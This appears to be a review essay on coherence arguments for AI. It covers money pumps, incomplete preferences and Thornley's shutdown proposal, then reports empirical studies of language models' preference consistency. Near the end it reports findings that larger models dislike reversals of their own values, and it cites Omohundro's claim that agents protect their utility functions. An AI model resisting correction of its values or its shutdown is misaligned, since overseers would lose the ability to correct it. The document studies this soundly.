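Thornley's post drew a good deal of criticism. One commenter found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example "that doesn't seem very dumb" of a powerful and economically useful system without it. Others doubted that a real agent would know what it will be offered later. The policy doesn't need that knowledge to stop the simple money pump, but without it an agent might have to choose between options that are all worse than one it gave up.

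A more ambitious reply is that agents with gaps would choose to get rid of them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza, where either can veto a change of topping. Their utilities for the three that matter are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have preference gaps between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and they may get stuck with mushroom if nobody offers them pepperoni directly.

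Before any offers arrive, John and David can agree to drop these two vetoes. John loses 1 and David gains 2 when mushroom changes to anchovy, while David loses 1 and John gains 2 when anchovy changes to pepperoni. If the changes happen equally often, both gain overall. If one would happen more often than the other, they can drop each veto only with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. Either way, they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with gaps of this form has a reason to complete its preferences by contract, commitment or self-modification, though Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier.

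Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. The proposal fails if such systems would fill in the missing preferences themselves.

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their own argument, including that the two parties may disagree about which offers are coming, and that the model has them plan ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade. The more serious problem seems to be that their agent never trades one option for another when it prefers neither. An agent following Thornley's policy may swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, and need only refuse to go back to mushroom after that. It can make the same gain without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. Later formal work supports this with a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. However large the decision tree,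 an agent following the rule could not have done better given what it knew and valued. Wentworth and Lorell are still right that an agent which always stays put when it has no preference will miss some gains, and so has a reason to change at least that habit.

### What immunity is worth

Bales is less worried about completeness, and suspects that the money pump for completeness does work as a prediction about behaviour. He objects that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any chance of some disaster, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of it, then a 1 per cent chance, then a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on without end. Each penny buys a lower chance of disaster, so the agent suffers no sure loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Gustafsson agrees that this is only almost a money pump. Bales adds that an advanced AI might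 well be like this, for example if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

This first objection is limited, since there are workable theories of choice without continuity. Bales's second objection is more serious, because he doubts that advanced systems would bother to become immune to money pumps. An exploitable preference does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right things to trade, or if events happen to have the same effect. People usually take advantage of each other through threats, fraud or better information, and immunity to money pumps doesn't protect against any of these.

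The drawbacks of pursuing consistency are more certain than the benefits. Effort that goes into consistency can't go into other things, such as learning how financial markets work. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail. Successful institutions often have inconsistent preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a company board of these three has circular preferences under majority vote. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though their companies operate in a very competitive environment.

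Repairing a cycle can even work against the agent that does it. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor without the cycle. The successor must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will pay to turn C into A. Its maker prefers C to A, so from the maker's point of view the successor is spending resources to make things worse. (This assumes that the maker cares about what happens and not about who brings it about.)

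An agent has a clearer motive to remove a time inconsistency than to remove a cycle in its preferences. Removing a cycle means giving up something it wants now. A hyperbolic discounter that fixes its inconsistency on Monday loses only the ranking it would have had on Tuesday, which it has never held.

### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Bales's third objection is that the argument's conclusion, taken alone, doesn't let us predict how an agent will behave. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent may have circular preferences, but it could also value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case it bought exactly what it wanted each time. In general, you can fit a utility function to any behaviour by assigning 1 to whatever the agent does and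 0 to everything else.

Gustafsson answers this by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference. This works as a standard of rationality, but a prediction about AI depends on what the system actually cares about, which may be strange.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had used the same observation in 2018 to argue against inferring danger from coherence. Systems are worrying when they pursue goals in the ordinary sense, gathering resources and steering towards the same result from many starting points. But a creature that only twitches on the ground can also count as maximising expected utility, if it wants exactly that series of twitches, so coherence doesn't imply the pursuit of goals in this sense.

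Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but thinks what matters is how likely different kinds of behaviour are, which it misses. An observer may be able to rationalise a series of choices that is incoherent given the agent's actual preferences. In her example, an assistant program buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and finally takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for a membership whose extra classes you can't attend. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence, but if it wanted you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and weighed the two differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

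Grace expects such changes to make an agent less conflicted but otherwise leave it much the same. A program that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is very unlikely to start strongly preferring one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes less and so pursues its goals more effectively. This seems right for an agent that already has something like goals. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans still have Allais's preferences after hundreds of thousands of years.

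AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, sets out when pressure to become coherent would change an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Its makers could also make it more coherent. An agent with only a slight inconsistency may never meet these demanding conditions.

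### The argument at its strongest

Yudkowsky's version is more careful than the three-line argument. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He claims that a powerful system may still waste resources in ways too subtle for humans to notice, but if we can't see it defeating its own aims, we do best to model it as having consistent probabilities and utilities.

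His best example, which involves no trader, is a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such waste, he must spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind and doesn't care about money. This leaves aside options too large for the budget.

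This also partly answers the objection from incomplete preferences. Suppose the administrator has a gap between saving children and saving old people. He could choose any of several efficient budgets, each of which implies a rate of exchange between the two groups. But if this year's and next year's budgets imply different rates, he could usually have saved more of both groups by planning the two years together. So he has a reason to use the same rate in both years, even though his preferences don't determine what that rate should be.

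The example works because it assumes that the administrator cares about results and pays for all of them from one budget. Under those assumptions, much of the coherence argument holds. It gives us reason to expect that a capable system pursuing outcomes with limited resources will avoid series of choices that lead back to where it started, and will make roughly consistent trade-offs where waste would seriously set back its goals. It doesn't show that the system must satisfy all four axioms, or that it will care about outcomes at all.

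Defenders of the argument find that missing assumption in the way developers train AI. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, so if the score depends on later results, training will discourage both strategies that run in circles and a preference for running in circles. This is a good reason to expect systems trained on results to pursue results, but it comes from facts about training rather than from a theorem about preferences. It also applies mainly to situations like those in training. An inconsistency that never reduces the system's reward during training can persist, like the flaw in Omohundro's bird.

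## How consistent are the preferences of today's AI systems?

If training removes only the inconsistencies that lower a system's reward, today's systems should be consistent in some respects but not others. Researchers have tested this mostly on large language models, which learn first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. They usually offer a model many pairs of options and record its choices. "Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model wants anything.

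### How patient are language models?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers yield a number k, assuming that a reward t days away has a weight of 1/(1+kt).

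| Who answered | k | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B (a small open model) | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days |

By this measure, the models discount the future five to eight times less steeply than ordinary people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used a second method, in which they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed for each question and varied the later sum until the model switched its choice. By that method, however, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, which makes it less patient than the control group.

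Some of the switching points made little sense. When Qwen3-4B had to write out its reasoning first, it took $31 today over $620 in a week. In the role of a heroin user, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, although its written reasoning favoured the immediate money both times. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had at once, explaining that waiting would help with impulse control.

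Researchers also disagree about the shape of the discount function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much in 1 to 60 months. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better in larger models. The study's main analysis leaves out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports instead that language models discount exponentially while people discount hyperbolically.

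That study also found that the models, like people, were more patient when the sums were larger, which may help to explain the conflict. In the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, the later sum needed to match $1,000 grew with the delay. A model that discounted any given sum exponentially could therefore seem more patient over long delays, as if it discounted hyperbolically.

A model's patience can also depend on its instructions. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the discount factors that their choices implied. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came near it. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented, and grok-3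 gave the same answer in every trial. A model that becomes more patient on request is doing what the user asked, but its discount rate under one prompt may then be a poor guide to its choices under another.

### Choosing money that arrives too late

Some choices are mistakes under any discount function. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 prompts that offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also set a time horizon for the decision. In 288 of them the horizon was one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

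On those prompts, the small model at the centre of the study, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose the money that would arrive too late about half the time, because it nearly always took whichever option was listed first. Swapping the order left its answer unchanged in at most 6 per cent of cases. The leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

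A model could get a perfect score without reasoning about the deadline. The smaller Claude models seem to have followed a simple rule of taking the early money whenever the horizon was under ten years. When the prompt set no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later, larger sum 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it over 90 per cent of the time in either position, so its preference looks more genuine.

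### Would a model keep to its own plan?

None of these results shows whether a model would abandon a plan. Answers given on a single occasion can't show that, whatever curve fits them, and the same was true of the Canadian subjects' answers.

A direct test would give a model the same choice in advance and again when it is time to act. On Monday, the model would choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. It would then do unrelated work, learn nothing relevant to the choice, and choose again on Tuesday. Models also change their answers for no good reason, so the tester would need to ask some of them twice on the same day and vary the order of the options. Only switches towards the earlier reward beyond those seen in the same-day repeats would point to time inconsistency.

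The tester would also have to decide whether to show the model its earlier answer. By default, a language model keeps no memory between conversations, so unless it is shown Monday's answer, it has no plan to keep or abandon. If it is shown the answer, it may repeat it only because having it in the prompt makes repetition the likely continuation. A fair test would probably need both versions.

None of the studies described here ran such a test, and perhaps nobody has published one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn settings to future work.

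The nearest thing to a test of planning is an experiment from the US Federal Reserve Board. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) put models through a simulated job search, based on a standard economic model in which a worker receives wage offers one at a time and accepts one or waits for the next. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the offers a model accepts imply a discount factor. Consistent preferences explained the models' choices less well here than in simple games about dividing money, and the preferences were more fragile. This is a reason to doubt that answers to one-off questions carry over to decisions that unfold over time. The experiment could test planning if the researchers asked each model before the search for the lowest wage it would accept, then checked whether it kept to that.

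*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap for social preferences. It used 15 established tests to measure how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The results didn't consistently predict what the models did in three games about shared resources and common goods. But estimates based on play in one game helped predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some stable structure that the tests missed.

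### Does coherence rise with capability?

There is much more evidence on whether models' preferences are consistent at a single time. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They picked sets of three outcomes at random and checked for preference cycles. If a model chose by coin toss, a quarter of these sets would contain a cycle. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

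These choices were between descriptions and had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. Each choice was between two Quora-style questions to answer or two pieces of professional work to begin. On the questions, the probability of a cycle was lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend comes from weaker models choosing by position in the list. Excluding the models that did so strongly weakened the correlation to −0.60 on questions and to −0.25 on professional tasks, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is fair if the worry is exploitation, because a trader can choose the order of the options. But the effect of position makes the falling number of cycles weaker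 evidence that capable models have more orderly preferences about the tasks themselves.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) set a harder test. They took 100 of the statements used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Versions of a statement about a medical treatment, for instance, might range from slight relief to a complete cure. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable one before it. On average, the models met this standard across all seven versions in only 59.5 per cent of cases.

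| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The scores don't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. That holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it.

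The results of the two tests are closer than they look. To pass the harder test, a model has to avoid a dip at each of six steps, and even a fall from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure. A model with an independent 92 per cent chance of avoiding a dip at each step would pass about 60 per cent of the time.

The tests also look for cycles among different kinds of outcomes. When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two versions of the same statement side by side, the models chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. But their choices weren't always consistent with this when each version was compared with a third statement. A model might prefer a cure to slight relief, slight relief to a new park, and the park to the cure, which is a cycle. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will rarely include two versions of the same thing, so models can have very few cycles among unrelated outcomes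 and many more among closely related ones.

The harder test can also give a model too high a score. A model that gives the same answer for all seven versions passes, because its choices never dip. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices also changed unusually little from the worst version to the best, which may explain some of its lead. Neither test was designed to separate indifference from a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to leave two options unranked.

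### Gambles and prices

To fit expected utility theory, a model must avoid cycles in its preferences and also value a gamble at the average value of the possible outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models came closer to valuing gambles this way.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic puzzles from psychology. In one puzzle, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In another, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final sums are the same, but most people take the sure option in the first and gamble in the second. On six puzzles about preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer once, the newer Claude 3 Haiku three times and the larger Claude 3 Opus four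 times. On ten questions about beliefs, such as forecasting from past data, more advanced models gave more correct answers. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models human preferences, including the inconsistent ones.

Reasoning seems to make models' preferences more consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models satisfied the four axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model choosing between a gamble and a sure sum almost always took whichever was worth more on average. But when a prompt told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled.

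Models are also inconsistent about prices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a customer's tastes to six models and asked for the most the customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another. The two sets of answers disagreed so much that no single utility function could fit both.

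An agent that traded on such answers could lose its customer's money. Suppose it values flight A at $300 and flight B at $380, but when asked to compare them directly, it values B at $120 more than A. It would pay $119 to swap A for B, sell B for $381 and buy A back for $299. The customer then has the original flight and $37 less.

### Random errors in long tasks

A model can also fail to pursue any goal consistently because its behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problems at least 30 times. They divided the models' errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts (such as always choosing the same wrong answer), and variance, which changes. They call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

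The random share of models' errors rose with the length of their reasoning or the number of actions they took, in science questions, programming tasks and tests of safety-related behaviour. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same problem and found that errors were more random in the longer ones, though accuracy was about the same, so the fact that harder problems take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern. As models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones.

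Random error can fall even as its share of total error rises. For example, a small model might have a total error of 20, half of it random, and a large model a total error of 5, four-fifths of it random. The large model is more reliable because its random error is 4 rather than 10 and its systematic error is 1 rather than 10.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems plausible for tasks like theirs, where the training target was close to what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a model towards the wrong target, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. They also found that averaging many attempts reduced the random part of the error, as theory predicts. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

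### Models that help to build their successors

Omohundro predicted that a system able to improve itself would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them. AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, as Anthropic, Claude's developer, discussed in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. This is self-modification of a kind, but a model that writes code or runs experiments for the next model under human supervision isn't necessarily choosing that model's preferences.

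The studies described here provide no evidence that any model has repaired its own preferences, because none of them looked for this. Reasoning before answering often makes a model's choices more coherent, but it doesn't change the model itself. Bini and colleagues made models somewhat more rational by telling them to think like an investor who maximises expected utility, but the models didn't initiate that change.

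Some evidence suggests that models would prefer to keep the values they have. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strong preferences. This fits Omohundro's claim that agents protect their utility functions, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models actively resisting change. Preferring to keep one's values is also different from preferring to make them consistent.

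At present, developers seem more likely than models to repair inconsistencies in a model's preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training signal to make models more coherent. They also suspect that training sometimes does this by accident. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which Ajayi and colleagues suspect made GPT-5.4 Mini more coherent than the full GPT-5.4. If so, a model can pass on more consistent preferences than its own even when no human or AI intended it.
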